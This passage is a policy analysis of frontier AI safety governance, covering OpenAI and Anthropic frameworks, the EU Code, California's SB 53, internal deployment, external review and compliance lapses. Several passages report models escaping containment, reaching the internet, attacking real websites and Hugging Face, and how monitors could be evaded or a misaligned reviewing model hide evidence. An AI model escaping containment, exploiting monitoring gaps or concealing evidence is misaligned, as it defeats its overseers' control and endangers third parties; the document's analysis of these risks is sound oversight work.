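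Another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

The rule on alerts would not have solved September's problem, because a person did acknowledge that alert. A stricter rule would pause the run unless someone had confirmed that the alert was false. OpenAI has since changed its research system to stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

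OpenAI described the guidelines as early and was still putting them into practice when it published them. They aren't part of the Preparedness Framework, so a reviewer can't treat a missing dissent report as a breach of it. Their main advantage is requiring an argument before the risk begins. The framework's safeguards during development start at the Critical level, and OpenAI had been training Astra for some time before it suspected that the model had reached that level.

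### Checks before staff get access

In November, OpenAI divided a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The table is based on the account by 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring | Testing of the environment by attack teams |
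| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model |
| External deployment | The public's tasks and systems | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

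OpenAI calls the move from research to internal deployment a large change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, the company tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions. It also uses the new model to replay records of its coding assistant's past work, to see how the model behaves. These replays resemble real use more closely than most invented tests, so the model may be less likely to recognise them as tests. They can still miss problems that appear only with new tools or longer tasks.

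Anthropic also has a review before internal deployment, described in its August Risk Report. Once staff have access, Anthropic relies on isolated environments, filters that block dangerous actions, reviews of code changes, and monitoring for problems afterwards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its automated-research levels.

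Monitoring after the fact becomes harder as use grows. If an internal model gave 5 million responses a day and misbehaved in 0.01% of them, staff would have 500 cases to deal with daily. They would need software to sort most of them, and a capable model might learn what that software overlooks.

If Anthropic internally uses a model that is significantly riskier than those it has already covered in public, its policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders may otherwise never learn of such a model. But Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly riskier, and it can use the model while it writes the analysis. The 30-day limit is also longer than the gap between Anthropic's two September system cards.

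When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for one. Anthropic's November restrictions and delays may have had other reasons, but its confidence in August now looks premature. It still listed its July 8 policy as current on December 2, so any changes it has made since the incidents are not yet policy commitments.

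### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has the clearest rules on internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

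These summaries are confidential, and SB 53 doesn't require a public transparency report until a developer makes the model available to others. A company could therefore use a model internally for years and tell only the state. The law also doesn't define "extensively", so a developer should define it in its framework, for instance as access for more than 100 staff or any permission to change training code.

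OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. SB 53 mentions that risk as one example of the risks from internal use. Other risks include an employee misusing a model with fewer filters than the public version. OpenAI may deal with this in its internal documents, but its public framework is narrower than the law.

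The EU's Code requires signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development, so its lighter checks apply before release. Signatories don't have to complete a full assessment until they put the model on the market. But Measure 4.2 also covers developing and using a model, so a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable can't just keep the model in-house and carry on as before.

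### The research exemption and the Commission's plans

It is less clear whether the EU can enforce any of this before release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes from its scope research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the 2026 tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

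Their argument is strongest for a model the developer never meant to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved in OpenAI's July incident was of this kind. A regulator could answer that Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

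The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it seems not to cover these tests, which reached real systems although the developers had intended to keep their models contained. The Commission would have a better case if the model was already on the market when the developer tested it, because the exemption covers only earlier work. The first thing to check in each incident is therefore when the developer released and tested the model.

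Routine internal use is harder to describe as research. The Act's recitals exclude a developer's purely internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to write and maintain its public chatbot might not qualify for this exclusion. The exemption probably covers contained tests of an unreleased model, but not everything a developer does with a model before launch.

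The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

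A developer that doubts its safeguards can keep a model for its own use. Criminals without access to the model can't jailbreak it, and a company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers. The company can also use the model to improve its security and safety research while it works on better filters. These are good reasons to delay a release if misuse by the public is the main danger.

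Keeping a model inside the company does much less to reduce the other dangers. Thieves can still steal the weights, and the model may have more access to sensitive systems than it would have outside. Staff may also use versions with fewer restrictions. In its non-binding recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says developers should restrict what even the chief executive can do with a model once it reaches the automated-research threshold.

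Outsiders also have less chance to find mistakes. Customers can't report strange behaviour in a model they have never used, and independent researchers can't test it without the developer's permission. The public learned about Model 2 from Anthropic's own Risk Report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing a lot that it did not have to. A less open company could keep such a model secret, and governments would then underestimate what AI can do.

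A developer that uses a model only internally should assess the risks of theft and misalignment as thoroughly as it would before a release, and let an external evaluator examine the model. It can put off only the work on misuse by the public, which it should complete before deciding to release the model.

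## Assigning responsibility and checking that the framework is followed

Safety frameworks leave many decisions to judgement, such as whether a model has reached a threshold or a safeguard works well enough. The people who make them usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Whether the company follows its framework therefore depends heavily on who these people are, who can overrule them and who checks their work.

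### The four roles in the EU Code

Measure 8.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- **Oversight.** A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, supervises how the company manages risk. An independent council can do this instead.
- **Ownership.** The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, have to manage it. They can assign parts of the job to managers below them.
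- **Support and monitoring.** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for the risk assessments and monitors how the company handles the risks.
- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone similar, checks whether the whole arrangement is adequate and tells the board or an independent body.

Suppose a head of product has promised customers a new model on Friday, and on Wednesday testers find that its filter misses attacks the old one caught. The head of product should be responsible for fixing this, because they can assign engineers to it or move the launch. But they shouldn't decide how serious the test result is, because they would be judging whether to miss their own deadline. The Code therefore bars the executive in charge of monitoring from also running research or product development.

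Separating the jobs doesn't remove the pressure, because both executives probably report to the same chief executive. This is why the Code also calls for someone to report to the board on the arrangement.

Under the Code, a company is presumed to comply with this measure if it fills all four roles in this way, and smaller companies can use simpler versions. Measure 8.2 also requires that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk officer who has to ask the research team for machine time before every test is less independent of that team.

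### Who can stop a release

Anthropic and OpenAI don't use the Code's titles in their public frameworks, so the table lists the closest match for each. The Google column is based on the company's February 2025 framework.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee; for the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland | Internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council |
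| Ownership | Chief executive | Chief executive or a person they designate | Not specified |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Assurance | Internal reviews, and an outside review of procedure about once a year | Assessment of its legal framework at least once a year | Periodic review by the AGI Safety Council |
| Final decision on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | A governance body, for models at a critical level |
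| Power to overrule | Board, through its general authority over management | Board | Not specified |

At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee can release a model against the advice of the company's safety experts. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the decision can be made without the group's participation. The Preparedness Framework states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The company's leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

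The board can reverse the decision, but only if it finds out in time. OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board when the chief executive rejects the group's advice. Adding that requirement would impose almost no burden. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 are stricter, since they let any one of several senior leaders veto a training run.

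Anthropic gives its safety officer more power. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models, and reviews major contracts to see whether they fit the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, so the officer can presumably block a release by refusing to approve it, although the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

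The officer has many other duties, including interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and handling complaints that the company has broken it. The policy doesn't bar the officer from also running research. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. The Code's monitoring role is meant to prevent this kind of combination. Anthropic could comply with the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone else, so a reviewer should ask who holds it.

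Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic regularly briefs the Trust on its models and risk analyses and consults it on changes to the policy. But the board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

As an exception, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report when an argument from marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is a good rule because the argument is tempting, and people with less at stake in the launch should examine it. However, the policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major. If the executives who wrote the report decide, they could avoid the extra approval by describing the argument as one consideration among several.

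OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. The framework doesn't specify whether that board can stop a European release that the chief executive in California has approved. A regulator could ask for an example of a decision that the Irish board changed or delayed.

### Staff who raise concerns

Employees may know about a problem long before the board does. At OpenAI, two employees warned top executives about security months before the July 2026 incident. A reporting channel is useful only if reports go to someone who can act on them and isn't the subject of the complaint.

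Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

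Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses (contract terms that forbid criticism of a company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 it added an informal way for employees to ask whether something might break the policy. This should help because someone who is only puzzled by a decision may not want to file a complaint against a colleague.

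Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can raise concerns through a separate company policy, and OpenAI will track and investigate them and correct confirmed breaches. The framework itself doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting these breaches to the board.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the authorities about a serious danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify for the protection against retaliation, though such people sometimes see what the safety team has missed.

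In Europe, Measure 8.3 of the Code treats the absence of retaliation, active use of reporting channels, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to speak up as signs of a healthy risk culture. These signs help a reviewer interpret a lack of complaints, which could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited and urged the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

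Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the other cleared employees get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. That is reasonable, but the policy relies on employees who see the unredacted report to object if the public version is misleading, so it matters whom Anthropic chooses. They should include some who don't report to the people who wrote it.

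### Yearly reviews

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Report on time, whether 200 employees received it and whether the board got its quarterly updates. The review doesn't assess whether a risk rating of "low" was right.

OpenAI promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months. Its legal team chooses the factors to consider, such as new laws, incidents elsewhere in the industry or changes in what models can do. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the EU's Code, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this. The framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to take part. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor.

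### External review of Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy also requires outsiders to review the reasoning in a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report.

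Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. They also need good reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic consults the board on the choice of reviewer, and the Trust must approve it.

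The EU's Code defines independence for external evaluators more strictly than Anthropic does, ruling out any financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A consultancy that earned 40% of its income from Anthropic might meet Anthropic's definition but would have trouble meeting the Code's.

Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the public redactions are fair. They also say where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They must not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic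 treated them.

These terms are good but have two weaknesses. First, the review starts after the chief executive has approved the report, so it can embarrass the company but will rarely change the decision. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. Second, the Trust can ask for a private review, in which case the public might never learn what the reviewers thought.

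### What the reviewers found

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk analyses, including some from before the current policy. The first covered a 2025 pilot report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed, and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (METR, 2026).

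METR's May review (METR, 2026) was much more critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before being able to fully automate it.

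METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

The rating was probably right, although the report didn't prove it. METR's findings are useful because they judge the conclusion separately from the evidence for it. A company that reaches a correct conclusion from weak evidence may use the same method on the next model and get it wrong. But METR's review came out more than two months after the report, and by then Anthropic had assessed a much stronger model, Mythos Preview.

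No outside organisation reviewed the August Risk Report at the Trust's request, and Mowshowitz argues that the Trust should at least ask for a review next time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, check whether the draft left out or misrepresented what the company knew, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review found the section it covered candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that was especially informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

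An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than a visiting expert, and this one found real problems. But the report covered the risks of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5 itself, so a misaligned model could have hidden evidence. The Trust could have asked a human reviewer to read the redacted account and say whether the public needed it.

### Known lapses

In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had not fully followed its original policy in the first year. Two were the late round of tests and the unproven safety margin described earlier. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy without updating the policy, and it had left some basic elicitation techniques out of its tests, such as letting a model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic found these lapses in its own review and judged that they posed minimal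 risk. Leaving out the elicitation techniques was probably the most serious lapse, because it could have made a model look less capable than it was.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that the filters are meant to stop.

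The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the filters, and also the logging that would have let staff notice. After finding the gap, Anthropic had another model check every message that people had sent during the period. The check flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from deliberate attack tests.
- 62 needed a closer look.

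Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen attack tests. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That may be right, but the company was still lucky. For most of that period, its policy allowed weaker filters for internal use and trusted users if access controls and monitoring compensated. The contractor platforms don't seem to have met even that standard, since they had poor vetting and no logs. Anthropic concluded that other similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

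The yearly procedural review might not have found this gap, since every report could have been on time while the filters were off. An internal auditor could have found it by listing every route to the model and sending a harmless test message through each to see whether the filter responded.

In the same month, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

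Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic ran a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by OpenAI's July incident. Developers should therefore search their own records when a competitor has an accident.

The best-known dispute about OpenAI's compliance concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

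OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra protections were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

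The Midas Project has the better argument on procedure, though OpenAI has some support. The framework's appendix lists a lack of autonomy among the claims that could show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. But that makes it part of the case for the safeguards, which the company should support with evidence, and not a reason to skip the requirement. OpenAI also published its interpretation in the system card released with the model, so nobody outside the company could challenge it before release.

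In OpenAI's favour, the rating was cautious. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. Regulators should avoid discouraging cautious ratings, but such a rating achieves less if the company doesn't apply all the protections that should come with it.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The allegation therefore remains unproven.

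The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that those models had reportedly worked independently for days and asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had also reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading but noted that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the threshold requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

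### What scoring studies measure

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices already present in the other frameworks.

A framework's score doesn't show whether the company follows it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by scoring 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies got no points for protecting their model weights.

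Even a score for compliance depends on what outsiders can see. A company might get zero for security because its security is poor or because it keeps the details secret. Neither method would have detected Anthropic's missing filters, because Anthropic had a detailed policy and didn't know it was failing to carry it out.

Averages can also hide serious failures. A company that scores 90% on nine equally weighted criteria and zero on the tenth averages 81%, but it isn't safe if the tenth criterion is whether the filters are on. A company can also score well on compliance by promising little. These studies are good for finding gaps in a framework and useful practices to copy, but a reviewer shouldn't treat a high score as evidence that a particular release was safe.

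### Independent verifiers and resident examiners

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers, including Anthropic, and decide which ones must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. Until governments set up such a system, auditors or standards bodies could do similar work under voluntary agreements.

METR tested part of this idea in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than it had received in earlier work with developers. METR wants the whole industry to accept periodic outside assessments of the risks from internal use, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Reviewing several companies together also lets an assessor notice when one has a safeguard that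 the others lack.

The main difficulty is who chooses and pays the verifier. If developers can hire anyone they like, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest and the Trust's approval of reviewers help, but the company can rewrite both. A regulator could deal with this by assigning verifiers to companies and collecting the fees itself.

Governments could also station examiners inside the companies, as American regulators already do at the largest banks and at every operating nuclear power plant. Resident examiners see daily work as well as finished reports. They could attend release meetings, watch how staff respond to alerts and ask for records without notice. In 2025, for example, an examiner who asked Anthropic for a week of logs from its contractor platforms might have discovered that the logs didn't exist.

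Examiners would need to understand the work, and governments struggle to hire people who do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged the Commission to recruit more quickly. Examiners who spend years in one company may start to share its assumptions, so regulators would have to rotate them. Examiners would also see valuable secrets, so they would need strong security of their own.

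A law would also have to specify what an examiner can do about a problem. If the examiner can only write to a regulator, the warning may come too late to affect a release planned for the next day. A power to stop any release would rely heavily on one person's judgement. A sensible compromise would let the examiner delay a release for a few days while senior officials review the evidence.

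## Reporting to regulators and the public

Regulators do not yet have examiners inside the companies, so they and the public depend mostly on what developers write about their own models. In Europe, the AI Office receives a long confidential report on each model. California requires a shorter public report, as will New York from January 2027. Either kind of report can arrive late or omit important information, so a reviewer needs to know what each should contain and when it is due.

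### Inside the EU Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* list the report's contents. The developer first describes how it built and trained the model, what the model can do and tends to do, and how the model differs from the company's others on the market. It also lists the versions it will sell or use and how their safeguards and risks differ. This list matters for models like Fable and Mythos, which have the same weights but block different requests.

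The description includes a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by GovAI, sets out what the specification must cover, including the model's principles, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and the topics on which the model should refuse requests. The developer must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. This information helps the AI Office distinguish faults from design choices. For example, if a shop's AI assistant reveals a discount code the shop told it to keep secret, that is a fault only if the specification puts the shop's instructions above the customer's.

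Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain its safety margins, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether governments or external evaluators influenced the decision. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Each condition should be specific enough to check, for example that customers can run the model unattended for more than eight hours.

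Under Measure 7.3, the developer provides all the test results that help explain the risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any comparison with human scores. It also compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers bring out its full ability. A large difference means the decision depends heavily on the safeguards.

For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. These let the AI Office check whether the developer has interpreted a score correctly, but five is a low minimum. If the model's tools crashed in 10% of the runs and the testers counted every crash as a failure by the model, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including such a run (1 − 0.9^5), while 50 would have a 99.5% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever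 a score is close to a threshold.

The same measure requires the developer to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months (including with the help of other AI models), how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. The Code allows for these plans to change, so the AI Office can't treat them as promises, but it can ask why the developer never introduced a planned safeguard.

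Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from external evaluators and outside security reviewers, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it has to show that one of the exemptions applied. This requirement is subject to existing confidentiality agreements, so a restrictive contract could keep an evaluator's report out of the file. A developer that wants the AI Office to see the report needs a contract that allows it.

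Finally, Measure 7.5 covers changes that affect risk management more widely. For example, a developer might find an efficient way to spread training across many distant data centres, which could make large training runs harder to detect. It might also notice that its model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which could weaken a safeguard that other companies also use.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to a model card, also called a system card. Both show how a company applied its framework to one model, but a developer largely chooses what goes into its card, while the Code prescribes the contents of a Model Report.

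### A calendar for one release and one update

In this invented example, a large software company has signed the Code and plans to release its first frontier model on March 2, 2027. In June, it gives the model a web browser, which materially changes what the model can do.

| Date in 2027 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| January 1 | New York's deadline for large developers to register |
| January 11 | The company notifies the Commission that the model meets the EU's systemic-risk threshold |
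| February 8 | Last day to confirm the safety framework, four weeks after that notice |
| February 15 | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted framework, if the company confirmed it on February 8 |
| March 2 | Release. The Model Report and the state transparency reports are due |
| March 23 | Last day for the Model Report if the company can use the 15-business-day delay |
| June 7 | The company finishes reassessing the model with the browser and confirms the updated Model Report |
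| June 10 | Users get the browser. A new transparency report is due if this is a substantial modification |
| June 14 | Last day to give the AI Office the updated Model Report |
| December 14 | Next six-monthly update due, if the AI Office received the last one on June 14 |

"Confirming" a document means giving it the approvals that the company's own rules require. The Code requires a company to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In this example, those deadlines fall on February 8 and February 16, so the company must meet the earlier one.

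The company can delay the Model Report only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also provide an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes to the risks. The AI Office would then have the company's conclusions in early March but might not receive the test results behind them until March 23, three weeks after the model's public release. A company that has finished its assessment should rarely need the delay, because most of the report records work it has already done.

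The rule for updates has a similar gap. The company must finish the new assessment and the updated report before users get the browser, but it then has five business days to give the AI Office access. In this example, the AI Office might not see the report until four days after the browser goes live. The 15-day delay can apply to updates too, which could push delivery back to July 5.

### What regulators see and what the public sees

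| Document | What a regulator receives | What the public receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them | A summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | By release, then with each update |
| Transparency report | Nothing beyond the public version | The whole report, apart from redactions | At or before release |
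| System card | Nothing, unless the developer includes it in another report | The whole card, as the developer chooses to write it | Usually at release |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Nothing that the law requires | A redacted version | Every three to six months |

The public summary of a Model Report needs to give only a high-level description of the assessment results and safeguards. The Code requires a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a developer could argue that publication isn't necessary. American state law partly closes that gap by requiring the largest developers to publish some information about each new frontier model.

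The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets modest minimum requirements for transparency reports. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and report how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that requirement by saying so.

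One document can meet the requirements of both California and New York. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. This is right for the transparency reports but slightly overstated for the frameworks, because New York requires some details that California does not.

The public version gives the least detail where the law requires "summaries". A developer could write that it had assessed the risk of cyberattack and found it acceptable, and claim to have summarised both the assessment and the result. A court might reject such a short summary, but the law sets no minimum length and does not list the figures a summary must include. A useful summary would give at least the threshold, the scores, the version tested and the main reason to doubt the result.

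### Why a Risk Report does not replace a report on each release

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain more analysis than either state requires. Williams and Freund think the reports make the company more transparent, but note that the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

A periodic report can't replace a release report because it may come out months after the model does. If Anthropic published a Risk Report on January 15 and released a new model on January 20, the next report could come as late as July 15. Customers would have used the model for almost six months without a public assessment, unless Anthropic judged it capable enough to need a separate analysis. The transparency report required by state law and the Model Report required by the Code are both due by the day of release.

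The two kinds of report also differ in scope. Anthropic's policy doesn't use the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could conclude in a Risk Report that catastrophic risk is low without addressing an attack that kills 60 people, which the laws' definition would cover.

The case for periodic reports is reasonable. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers need not repeat it for every release. This would save work on closely related models, such as a cheaper version of an existing one. Risk Reports also cover internal models and company-wide safeguards, which don't fit easily into a card about one product. The best arrangement is to combine periodic Risk Reports with a short report at each release that lists which parts of the last Risk Report still apply and which have changed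 with the new model.

### Redactions and omissions

California and New York both let a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an attorney general who suspects abuse could later ask a court to compare the two versions.

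The Code's public summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. Anthropic says the information it redacts from Risk Reports includes details of its training methods and the organisations it works with.

Some redactions are clearly justified. Publishing the exact prompts that got past a filter for biological content in a model card would help attackers more than other readers, but the developer could still publish the success rate and the number of attempts. A redaction is suspicious when it removes the result as well as the method, or when the stated reason is so general that it could justify redacting any paragraph.

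Readers can at least see a marked redaction, whereas nothing marks the place where a developer simply left something out. A reader can find many such omissions by comparing documents:

- **The framework.** Every risk area with a threshold should have a result in the report. If the framework covers cyberattacks and the card doesn't, the reader should ask why.
- **The previous card.** Developers sometimes have good reasons to drop a test, such as saturation, but they should say so. A test that disappears just after a model did badly on it deserves a question.
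- **Outside evaluators' own reports.** If an evaluator describes a serious finding that the developer's card doesn't mention, the card has left out something material.
- **The conclusion.** If the card rates a risk as low, the evidence it shows should be enough to support that rating. If it isn't, either the rating is weak or the real evidence is missing.

Readers can also spot missing information from the reported figures. If a model card reports that attackers failed in 98% of attempts, readers need to know how many attempts there were. That rate could mean one success in 50 attempts or 200 in 10,000, and in the second case readers also need to know whether all 200 used the same trick.

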